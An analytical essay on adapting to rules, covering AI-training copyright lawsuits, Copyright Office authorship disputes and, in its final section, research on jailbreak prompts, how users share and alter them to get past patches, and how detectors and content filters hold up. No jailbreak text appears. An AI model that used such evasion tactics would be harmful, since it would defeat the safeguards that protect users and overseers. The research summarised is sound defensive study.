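Judge Alsup had rejected the same idea two days earlier in *Bartz*. He assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, but he compared this to teaching schoolchildren to write well and held that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because one person with a model can produce countless books with little effort. He thought earlier courts could ignore dilution because one similar book rarely does much damage to another.

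For the Kadrey authors, he listed four things that the evidence left unanswered:

- whether Llama could write such books, or soon would be able to
- whether those books competed with the authors' own
- how much they reduced the authors' sales
- how much smaller the threat would be if companies could not train on the authors' books

### The authors' case against OpenAI

The fullest attempt to supply this evidence is in New York, where authors and news publishers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a group of lawsuits overseen by Judge Sidney Stein. The authors include George R.R. Martin, John Grisham and Jodi Picoult. On September 4, 2026, both sides asked for *summary judgment*, a decision without a trial on points where the important facts are not in dispute.

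The authors suing OpenAI almost certainly made their dilution claim before *Kadrey* was decided. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), their complaint alleged that its models can create books at "the press of a button" and that these displace the authors' own. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief that largely takes OpenAI's side, cites document 276 in the case file as a set of slides dated June 27, 2025, two days after *Kadrey*. The complaint is document 183, which places it 93 documents before the slides.

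They could still have got the idea from Chhabria. The Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) describes him repeatedly asking about market flooding at a hearing on May 1. But others had already discussed the idea, including Matthew Sag in a 2024 article that Chhabria cited.

The stronger sign of *Kadrey*'s influence is the authors' evidence. Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) begins its dilution argument by quoting Chhabria, then offers evidence on several of the points where he had found it missing. A court can test this evidence, because the other side can check the data, question the experts and file a rival study. Whether dilution counts as harm is a question of law that can't be tested in the same way, and Alsup and Chhabria gave opposite answers to it without measuring anything.

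The authors rely partly on statements by OpenAI staff to argue that the models can write competing books. Tarun Gogineni, hired in 2022 to lead work on writing quality, called the displacement of authors "acceptable economic disruption". In 2025 he tweeted that his "research mission" was for GPT models to write the last two books of Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*. Such statements are good evidence of what an employee wanted or expected, but they don't show that anyone bought an AI-written book instead of one of Martin's.

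The authors cite academic research on market effects. One group of researchers found that the number of new books surged after ChatGPT launched, and another found that AI-generated books were reaching the top of the Kindle charts across genres. One paper reported a "depressive effect" on sales of human-authored books. As books with a lot of AI-generated text took places at the top of the market, books without it sold worse as a category than before. The authors also give AI's share of new books, but the figure is redacted in the public version of their brief.

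This evidence is far more than the Kadrey plaintiffs offered. Its main weakness is the link to the particular authors suing OpenAI and to OpenAI itself. OpenAI says these authors have admitted they know of no books generated by its models and no particular lost sales. The Kindle research covers whole categories of books, which may include many by less famous writers.

The authors may also have trouble showing how much of the threat comes from the copying. They argue under the first fair use factor that OpenAI could have built a working model without their books, so it had no good reason to copy them. But their argument under the fourth factor depends on those books having made the models better competitors. Both can be true, since a model trained without novels might handle emails well but write worse fiction. To measure the harm, however, the authors would need to show how much worse its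 fiction would be.

OpenAI says that any single book is an "infinitesimally small part" of its training data, but also that it needed so much text that using entire books was reasonable. The second argument creates a difficulty for OpenAI, because the more useful books were to the models, the easier it is to believe that copying them helped the models compete with authors.

### OpenAI's sales data

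OpenAI argues first that dilution is not a harm the law recognises, and then that the authors have not suffered it anyway. For the second argument it relies on an economist, Gregory Leonard, who carried out three analyses:

| What Leonard examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Sales of the authors' books before and after the launch of OpenAI's products | No systematic decrease in the trend |
| Prices of some of the books | No statistically significant effect |
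| Sales trends of over 100 of the books, compared with books not used in training | No statistically significant difference |

The last comparison is a poor test of dilution. It could show whether training on a particular book hurts that book's sales, but an AI-written thriller competes with every thriller, including those OpenAI never used. If AI-written books reduced sales of both groups equally, Leonard would find no difference between them. He also left out some books because their sales were too low, and Chhabria thought less popular books were most at risk.

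The analysis of sales before and after launch is more relevant, and it is evidence against the idea that these authors have already lost many sales. It is weaker evidence about future sales or other writers. Leonard's results and the academic research could both be right, because readers may keep buying Grisham while unknown thriller writers lose sales to AI. The authors best able to fight a long lawsuit may therefore be among the least affected by dilution. Such large differences in harm between members could also be a problem for the proposed class action.

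The figures on direct copying favour OpenAI more clearly. Its expert searched 95 million outputs from 20 million ChatGPT conversations for passages from the authors' books and found 14 instances, 12 of them no longer than 32 words. The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, almost all of them asking the models to continue passages from the books. The longest result was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the novel. In the news publishers' cases, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The authors therefore need the dilution argument much more than they would if ChatGPT regularly reproduced their books.

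The authors say they don't need sales data. They rely on *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, inferred market harm by logic. The Kadrey authors had tried the same argument. Chhabria answered that the harm in *Hachette* was obvious because the Internet Archive had offered free copies of whole books, whereas dilution requires a long chain of inferences about what people will write, sell and buy.

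The authors will find it hard to win on dilution without a trial, because they must show that the important facts are beyond dispute. To stop OpenAI from winning without a trial, they need only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to side with them. They have a realistic chance of doing that, but only if Judge Stein accepts that dilution counts as market harm. If he agrees with Judge Alsup that it doesn't, their evidence of dilution becomes irrelevant.

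### The argument over the law

*The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 56 outside briefs, at least 44 of which discuss market dilution. Of all 56 briefs, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and 8 support neither.

The Authors Alliance, which supports broad fair use because authors build on earlier work, filed one of the briefs against the dilution theory. It calls dilution "ordinary competition" and argues that the fourth fair use factor covers substitutes for an author's protected expression, not new works that seek the same readers. It also warns that courts would not confine the rule to AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly argues that copyright law gives *Bridgerton* author Julia Quinn no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market if they copy nothing from her work, even if readers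 choose them.

The Department of Justice calls Chhabria's reasoning "deeply flawed". It notes that Joan Didion, as a teenager, typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and argues that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway something for everything she later published. This describes his reasoning unfairly, because Chhabria accepted that one competing writer would rarely do enough harm to matter.

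The department's better argument is that training and output are separate uses. Training reveals nothing to the public, so it cannot replace a book, and a court should judge any harmful output separately. If Stein accepts this, the dilution argument fails no matter how many books people generate with AI.

Both sides divide the copying in whichever way helps them. Authors want courts to judge downloading separately from training, as Alsup did, but to judge training together with the books that people later write with the model. OpenAI wants courts to treat downloading and training as a single use, but denies that competition from a model's non-infringing output can count against training. Both positions may be consistent, since the law may have good reasons to separate some steps and join others, but each side has to justify its division.

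On the plaintiffs' side, the Association of American Publishers warns that AI-generated books will cost publishers revenue and visibility. Unions in the creative industries quote an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre fiction authors would worry more about "substituting for them on Amazon" as the models improved. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, puts more weight on licensing, arguing that companies already pay for training data, so losing those payments is a real harm. It also argues that training is not transformative, meaning that its purpose is not sufficiently new.

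### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

Supporters of the plaintiffs gained a new precedent less than four weeks after the motions. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed a decision against ROSS Intelligence, as Madigan (2026) reports in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, short summaries of points in court opinions, from Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had rejected ROSS's fair use defence in February 2025. He found that the tool threatened both Westlaw's business and its opportunities to license data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit.

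The title overstates the ruling. The Third Circuit distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). ROSS copied material from a legal research service to build a rival one, while most uses of ChatGPT have nothing to do with replacing novels. The ruling also doesn't bind Stein, whose court is in the Second Circuit.

Bibas's recognition of a potential market for AI training data quickly attracted attention. MediaLawLetter's *Judge Grants Summary Judgment Against Fair Use Defense in AI Context* (2025) predicted that plaintiffs suing OpenAI would cite it. According to the law firm Baker Botts, that market was also at issue when the Third Circuit heard the appeal in June 2026. An appeals court can affirm a decision without adopting all of the trial judge's reasons.

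The authors suing OpenAI have cited *ROSS* for a different purpose. In their September brief, filed before the appeal ruling, they used Bibas's decision to argue that copying to build a competing product is not transformative. In October, the Copyright Alliance also cited the Third Circuit's ruling in its argument about transformation, not in its section on licensing markets.

### Licences as evidence

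For licensing, the authors rely mainly on the 1994 appeal ruling in the Texaco case, which Alsup had cited and which does bind Stein. The Copyright Clearance Center already sold licences for the kind of photocopying that Texaco's researchers did, so the Second Circuit counted the lost fees as market harm. The Center now offers licences for AI as well.

An AI company that buys licences to reduce its legal risk may therefore help prove that its unlicensed copying did harm. The paper counts more than 120 publicly disclosed licences between AI companies and content providers, and says that companies have paid well over $1 billion to license books for training or to compensate for past use. That description seems broad enough to include Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which alone would account for the whole amount but came from a ruling about piracy. The Copyright Alliance lists individual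 deals, including OpenAI's 2023 partnership with the news publisher Axel Springer.

Failed licensing negotiations can still become evidence in a copyright case. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but abandoned the effort after finding that a shadow library held most of the works on offer from certain publishers. When Meta later argued that a market for licences could not develop, Judge Chhabria replied that the company had been willing to pay for them.

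The risk that the 120 licences pose to companies depends on whether training is transformative. In 2006 the Second Circuit held that copyright owners cannot block a transformative use just by selling licences for it. Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative and gave the licensing market no weight. If Stein agrees with them, the licences will probably make little difference, but they could hurt the companies if he decides that training resembles Texaco's photocopying.

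An invented example shows how this could affect a company's decision. Suppose it faces a possible $100 million in damages, spread evenly over the works it copied, and has a 20% chance of losing. Its expected loss is $20 million. Licences covering a quarter of the works, including past copying, would cost $3 million:

| | Chance of losing on the other works | Expected loss | Net gain from licensing |
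|---|---|---|---|
| Licences have no effect as evidence | 20% | $15 million | $2 million |
| Licences help the remaining owners | 25% | $18.75 million | −$1.75 million |

A rise of only five percentage points makes the licences a bad deal on legal grounds alone. The company might still want them for other reasons, such as better data. It could also try to license more of the works at once, so fewer owners are left to use the contracts against it.

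AI companies can also pay for something other than permission to train. The Department of Justice notes that publishers have sold them access to real-time, paywalled and proprietary content, and could do so even if training were fair use. A contract for access is weaker evidence of a market for training rights, so AI companies have a reason to describe their deals as buying access. OpenAI already calls its agreements "commercial partnerships" and says they don't affect its fair use argument.

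## Claims of human authorship at the US Copyright Office

US copyright law protects only what a human being has created. This rule, which is separate from the issues in the lawsuits over training, limits copyright in what AI models produce. The US Copyright Office applies it whenever someone asks to register a work made with AI. Owners of American works generally have to apply for registration before they can sue over copying, and authors who had not registered in time missed out on the Anthropic settlement.

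The Office receives about half a million applications a year. Applicants describe in their own words what they created, and examiners rely heavily on that description. An applicant can therefore adapt to the rule by changing how they make works, or only how they describe them.

### Zarya of the Dawn

On September 15, 2022, the Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, an 18-page comic by the artist Kris Kashtanova, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023). Kashtanova had written the text but generated the images with Midjourney, a service that makes pictures from written prompts. The application did not mention Midjourney. The Office learned of its use from Kashtanova's social media posts, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. In October, the Office announced that it intended to cancel the registration.

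According to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?*, Kashtanova's lawyer argued that Kashtanova was the author of the images because Midjourney was merely a tool. The lawyer's fallback argument was that Kashtanova was the author of the comic as a compilation, having selected, coordinated and arranged the text and images. Creative Commons (2023) reports that Kashtanova claimed to have used "hundreds or thousands" of prompts.

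On February 21, 2023, the Office accepted the fallback argument and rejected the one about the images. *Zarya of the Dawn Expands Copyright Standards for AI-Generated Art* quotes the Office's reasoning that Midjourney's users have too little control over the pictures to be the "master mind" behind them. The Office replaced the registration with a narrower one. According to Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”*, the new registration covers the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of that text with the AI artwork. On this view, other people may copy a single picture of Zarya, but not the script or the comic as a whole.

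The Office turned the decision into general instructions 23 days later. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) compares a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist. Someone who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare can expect a poem on that subject, but the model determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

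Applicants must now disclose AI-generated material, exclude any that is more than trivial from their claim, and briefly explain what a human contributed. The Office also supplied wording for people who creatively arrange human and AI material. They can claim the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the two, which is almost exactly what the Office had just registered for Kashtanova. The Office told people who had already registered works without mentioning AI to correct the record or risk losing the benefits of registration.

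### Stephen Thaler's change of argument

Years earlier, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture produced by an AI system he built called the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the picture was "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused, and Thaler asked it twice to reconsider. Both times he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" and challenged the human authorship requirement itself. The Office's Review Board issued the final refusal in February 2022.

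Thaler then sued, and in court he added the argument that a human had created the picture, because he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". The district judge refused to consider this argument because it contradicted what Thaler had told the Office. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, the government's brief to the Supreme Court, quote the judge's criticism of Thaler's "attempts to transform the issue".

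The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Act does not define "author", but it ties the length of copyright to the author's life, passes some rights to a widow, widower or children, and requires a signature to transfer ownership. The court concluded that together these provisions make sense only if authors are human, though it did not treat any one of them as decisive.

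Thaler objected that a company can count as the author of what its employees create. The court answered that under the Act an employer is only "considered" the author, which transfers the rights in a human's work to the employer without making the employer its creator. The court declined to decide whether Thaler himself was the author because he had not argued this before the Office, and on appeal he used only one sentence to dispute that he had given up the argument.

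Thaler's wording kept changing on the way to the Supreme Court. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyer, Ryan Abbott, asked whether AI output could have copyright without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", which leaves room for an indirect or untraditional contribution. In his *Reply Brief* (February 2026), Thaler wrote about works "Created Using Computer Software", a description broad enough to fit most modern films.

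The government instead described the picture as one for which "no human author had been identified". Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, calls this a strategic reframing meant to confine the case to its unusual facts and leave open the harder questions about people who work with AI. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). Thaler had lost, but no court had decided how much a person using AI must contribute to be an author.

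### Jason Allen's prompts and the 2025 report

Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art award at a state fair. He claims to be the author of the image itself because he wrote hundreds of prompts to get it. The Office refused to register it, and Allen sued in Colorado.

In August 2025 Allen compared using Midjourney to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The comparison draws on an 1884 decision in which the Supreme Court held that photographs could be copyrighted. A defendant accused of copying a photograph had argued that a camera merely reproduces what is in front of it. The Court answered that a photographer can give "visible form" to their own idea.

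The comparison with photography works well for effort, since pressing a shutter takes almost none, but it is weaker on control. A photographer can usually see the scene before taking the picture, while someone who writes a prompt sees the image only after the model has produced it. Allen could reply that he steered the image towards what he had in mind over hundreds of attempts. In its 2023 guidance, the Office had already accepted that repeated prompts may give a user more influence, but it held that the system still determines how to carry them out.

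In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025 after a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments, the U.S. Copyright Office maintained its position that prompts alone do not give users enough control to count as authors of the output. It based this conclusion on "the functioning of current generally available technology". People who use AI only to assist their own creativity keep their copyright. Users can also own copyright in their own material where it remains perceptible in the output, such as a drawing they fed into the model.

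The Office had two main reasons for its conclusion about prompts. The first, according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, is that models do not follow instructions consistently. The second, according to Linklaters, is that even repeatedly revised prompts convey ideas, which copyright does not protect.

If models come to follow prompts reliably, the argument about inconsistency will no longer hold. The argument about ideas would still apply, though a prompt can be so detailed that it is hard to call it only an idea. A commentary on Mondaq criticizes the Office for never fully explaining why highly detailed prompts, combined with extensive refinement, would still not be enough, which seems fair. Because the Office tied its conclusion to current technology, it can also revise its reading later without a change in the statute.

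Allen's case could lead to a decision on the issue sooner. Edward Lee, the law professor who tracks AI copyright suits, filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. By January 2026, both Allen and the Office had asked Judge William J. Martinez to decide the case without a trial. Law360's list of developments in the case shows no ruling.

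### A Single Piece of American Cheese

On January 30, 2025, the day after it published the report, the Office registered a picture called *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image platform Invoke, had made it by generating an image entirely with AI and then altering it.

The Office had refused the application in August 2024. According to Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025), the two versions do not look very different, and the changes took ten minutes. But this time the Office accepted a claim to the selection, coordination or arrangement of the material, the kind of claim it had recommended in its guidance.

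Ten minutes of work can be enough for copyright, which has never depended on hours. Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* notes, in discussing Kashtanova's comic, that copyright requires only a "modicum of creativity". Keirsey made creative choices about the finished picture, whereas the Office's view is that Allen's prompts left those choices to Midjourney. An artist who wants a registration therefore has a good reason to edit the image briefly instead of spending hours on prompts.

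### Honest rewording and avoision

Kashtanova, Thaler, Allen and Keirsey each defended the work that the Office had objected to, changing at most how they described it or what they argued. Artists may still have changed their daily work in response to the rule. People come to the Office with finished works, so disputes like these would mostly produce new descriptions even if thousands of other artists had started drawing more by hand. Works begun after February 2023 would be better evidence of new habits. Keirsey's picture may be one, but a single picture by the head of an AI company is weak evidence about artists in general.

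Whether a new description is honest depends partly on whether the applicant claims less. Kashtanova's narrower registration gave up the images and kept what Kashtanova had written and arranged, so of the five responses to a rule, this is most clearly a case of fitting it.

Thaler wanted the same protection as before, but his claim that he "directed" the picture's creation is hard to reconcile with his own account that it was made "autonomously". He gained nothing from the new argument, and his main aim was probably to change the rule, since he had also petitioned the Supreme Court over whether an AI system could be an inventor under patent law. Allen is also trying to change the Office's interpretation, and he is open about how he made his image.

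Keirsey's claim is the hardest to judge. Copyright exists to encourage people to create things that benefit the public, and the appeals court in Thaler's case pointed out that machines do not respond to economic incentives. Giving someone control over a mostly machine-made picture because they made a few quick edits would do little to serve copyright's purpose.

Keirsey's registration is worded similarly to Kashtanova's, but it may protect much more. Someone can copy one picture from Kashtanova's comic without copying the arrangement. Keirsey's arrangement is within a single picture, so anyone who copies the whole picture also copies the arrangement. His supposedly narrow claim could work almost as well as a full copyright against someone who copies the whole picture. A court might still decide that a particular copier took only the unprotected parts.

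Making token edits just to get a certificate would be avoision, but one registration is not evidence that artists have begun doing this. Keirsey's choices may well have been creative enough to deserve the protection he got.

### Undisclosed AI material

An applicant can also just leave the AI out of the description. Doing this knowingly is evasion.

The Office reported in its 2023 guidance that some applicants had not disclosed AI-generated material but had named AI tools in the title or acknowledgments of the work. People trying to deceive an examiner would be unlikely to do that, so most of these applicants had probably not realised that their use of AI mattered. Kashtanova may not have realised it either. According to Morrison Foerster, Kashtanova said in the Instagram post announcing the first registration that they had been "open" with the Office about how they made the comic, though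 the Office disagreed.

These examples are very weak evidence of how common concealment is. They came to light because the applicants mentioned AI somewhere the Office could see. A novelist who used AI to generate half a book and told nobody would not be discovered this way, so the known cases probably over-represent honest mistakes.

The penalties also give some applicants little reason to disclose AI use. A registration certificate can serve in court as initial evidence that a copyright is valid. A court may disregard it only if the applicant knowingly gave the Office inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had the information been accurate. For a comic like *Zarya*, the Office would have narrowed the registration rather than refused it, so an author who deliberately hid the AI images might escape that penalty. The Office could still cancel the registration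 if it found out about the images, but it learned about Kashtanova's only because Kashtanova posted about them.

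## Jailbreak prompts after chatbot safety updates

Someone who asks a chatbot for forbidden help gets a refusal within seconds and can try again in different words. Users therefore learn quickly what the company blocks, and they learn again each time it changes its limits. An applicant to the US Copyright Office, by contrast, submits a finished work and waits for an examiner's decision.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that someone writes to make a model give answers its safety rules forbid. Most jailbreaks breach the company's terms of use and work only until the company notices them, so of the five responses to a rule, evasion fits best. (Testers who report what they find to the company are an exception.)

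A chatbot company and its users adapt to each other in a cycle. The company trains its model to refuse more requests, or changes its *filters*, separate programs that check what users send and what the model writes back. When users notice that a prompt has stopped working, some alter it and post the versions that work. Other people copy, rate and complain about these versions. The company can also read the posts, and it updates its model or filters again.

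Companies can change filters much faster than they can change models. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the newest jailbreaks, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Companies can retrain a small filter every week.

### Sharing prompts in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) followed the cycle through its first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, from 803 user accounts. The count relies on how the platforms' users labelled the prompts. Piet and colleagues reused the collection but kept only about 900 prompts as general-purpose jailbreaks, because many of the others served a single purpose.

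Only a few people seem to have kept repairing jailbreak prompts. Of the accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% shared just one, but 28 kept revising them for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most active account refined 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and people shared these for 42 days on average. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average, and one of the most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that prompts spread because they work, which is plausible, but a family with many prompts is also more likely to appear late in the sample, so size alone would explain some of the difference in duration. The figures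 measure how long people kept posting the prompts, which may be longer than the prompts kept working.

Until August 2023, 62% to 100% of each month's jailbreak prompts came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% came from websites that collect prompts. A family of related prompts usually reached these websites last, an average of 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

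One family of prompts took much longer to spread from Discord, reaching the websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Shen and colleagues think this was deliberate, because the prompts' writers had asked others not to post them publicly, where they might attract attention. The writers were anticipating an update and trying to delay it. Public collections therefore probably miss some of the most closely guarded prompts.

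### The November 2023 update

To see what OpenAI's updates achieved, Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 large families on three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked the same questions without a jailbreak for comparison. The table shows the share of attempts that got an answer.

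| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June version made almost no difference to how often the jailbreak prompts worked. In the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than 10% of the time, and a user was four times as likely to get an answer by asking the question without a jailbreak as with one. The model even refused to add one and one when the sum came with one of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. The model still answered forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak about as often as before, which supports this inference and suggests that OpenAI blocked familiar prompts without making the model refuse more of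 the questions.

A safeguard that recognises familiar prompts is easy to get around. When Shen and colleagues altered the prompts, the success rate of the most effective ones rose from 48% to as much as 86%, and they typically needed fewer than ten attempts to outperform the original prompt. The update had therefore made jailbreaking only slightly harder, since a user could copy a prompt and make a few changes. But the researchers made these changes themselves, and their data collection ended seven weeks after the update, too soon to tell how many users did the same.

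It is also unclear whether updates caused the older prompt families to disappear. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's patches may have ended the earliest one, which last appeared in October 2023. But six of the 11 large families last appeared before the November version came out, and the June version had hardly weakened them. OpenAI may have made changes to ChatGPT between June and November that the dated versions do not capture. People may also have lost interest or moved to newer prompts that worked just as well.

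### A detector that aged

Piet and colleagues trained a detector to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, using one month of data from early 2023. They then tested it on the following nine months without updating it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The detector was set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless prompts. The low rate matters because harmless prompts are far more common than jailbreaks. If a company receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would block about 1,000 harmless prompts, and a rate of 1% would block about 10,000, or ten for every jailbreak. A company can always catch more jailbreaks by blocking more harmless prompts, so the share of missed attacks means little without the false alarm rate.

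Weekly retraining recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts itself, and Piet and colleagues retrained it on those labels together with the older data. Over the whole period, the detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks without retraining and 0.3% with it. Retraining on correct human labels for every prompt did no better. In the final month, a detector retrained only monthly did as well as the weekly one.

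The method works when jailbreaks change gradually. Last week's detector still recognises most of this week's jailbreaks, labels them correctly and so gives the next version something to learn from. It needs a good start, though. In another test, Piet and colleagues used only one week of human-labelled data and allowed a false alarm rate of 0.3%:

| Retraining after one week of human labels | Missed jailbreaks |
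|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Monthly, with the detector's own labels | 4.4% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 2.7% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% |

Piet and colleagues also tested the detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak unlike anything in its training data. It caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. A second method, which checks whether a suspicious prompt can get a model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. Running the full check on every prompt would cost too much, so the method is more useful for finding new attacks than for blocking them.

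The data behind the rise to 5.5% are partly artificial. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated daily draws from 76 real prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts a day, each time with an equal chance of favouring those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest. The other jailbreaks came mainly from the collection by Shen and colleagues, and the 19,650 harmless prompts came from a log of real chatbot conversations.

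The detector's decline depends heavily on which of the 76 prompts were popular at a given time. According to Shen and colleagues, JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, shifting votes rather than new prompts probably caused much of the later change in the simulated data. Real traffic could change faster or slower than the simulated data.

Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to beat it. At most, the people who wrote these prompts were reacting to OpenAI and other companies. The rise to 5.5% therefore shows how a detector gets worse over time when nobody is trying to beat it. A company whose users are testing its filters should probably expect a faster decline.

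### Newer versions and complete systems

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models are harder to jailbreak than older ones, as they would be if companies learned something lasting from each round. They used three automated attack methods on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and found no consistent improvement.

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best, as in the earlier result, and its January 2024 successor was weaker. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 was also the best of its line, but the April version was worse. The newest GPT-4o tested was generally better than those before it. Among the smallest Llama models, the basic version of Llama 3 refused least often under two of the three attacks. The smallest Qwen models improved, but the newest mid-sized one was worse than its predecessors.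 All of these models are now well behind the leading ones, so the study is better evidence about how updates work than about how safe today's chatbots are.

One reason for the setbacks may be that safeguards can make a model worse at other tasks. The version of GPT-3.5 that best resisted jailbreaks was also the worst at simple classification tasks, such as telling whether a sentence is positive or negative. When Liu and colleagues gave a Qwen model extra safety training on about 20,000 examples, it refused more jailbreaks but became less accurate on three classification datasets. A company that sees this has a reason to loosen a safeguard in its next version. That could explain why GPT-3.5 became easier to jailbreak in January 2024, though only OpenAI could confirm it.

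Users also have to get past content filters, in addition to a model's own refusals. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, counted a jailbreak as successful only if it produced a harmful answer and the filters missed both the prompt and the answer. They tested ten attack methods on seven models with six filters. At least one filter could detect nearly every attack. One method succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo without filters, but five of the six filters caught every attempt.

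This looks like a big improvement on 2023, when Shen and colleagues found that three filters lowered the average success of jailbreaks by only 9, 3 and 2 percentage points. But the two studies used different attacks, and some of the newer filters catch jailbreaks well only because they flag so many requests. Xin and colleagues measured this overflagging with 417 plainly harmful requests and 417 on the same subjects that were harmless, such as a request for a history of bomb technology. They timed the filters in a separate test on a set of jailbreaks.

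| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% | 40.67 |
| OpenAI's o3 model, as a filter | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |

PromptGuard, a filter from Meta, flagged every harmless request, so its perfect score for catching harmful ones doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. When Piet and colleagues tested PromptGuard on their own data at a false alarm rate of 1%, it missed 13% of jailbreaks. LlamaGuard looks like the best balance of accuracy, speed and cost. The o3 model caught slightly more harmful requests than LlamaGuard, but it took about seven seconds and cost roughly one cent per check. All the false alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, since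 few people ask about sensitive topics such as the history of bombs.

Xin and colleagues mostly tested attacks designed to beat a model without filters. Their results are good evidence that a company can stop people who copy a known jailbreak, but don't show how well a complete system would hold up against someone who studies its filters and adapts to them.

### Expert effort as a price

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, employs people to jailbreak them. In May 2026 its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports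 that the cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

Hours and dollars like these measure *C*, the cost of adapting, from the attacker's side. A success rate can miss a rise in *C*, because it stays at 100% if experts eventually break every model, even when the work takes far longer than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes something like this. Its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, but expert effort differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's testing team, says the time needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models.

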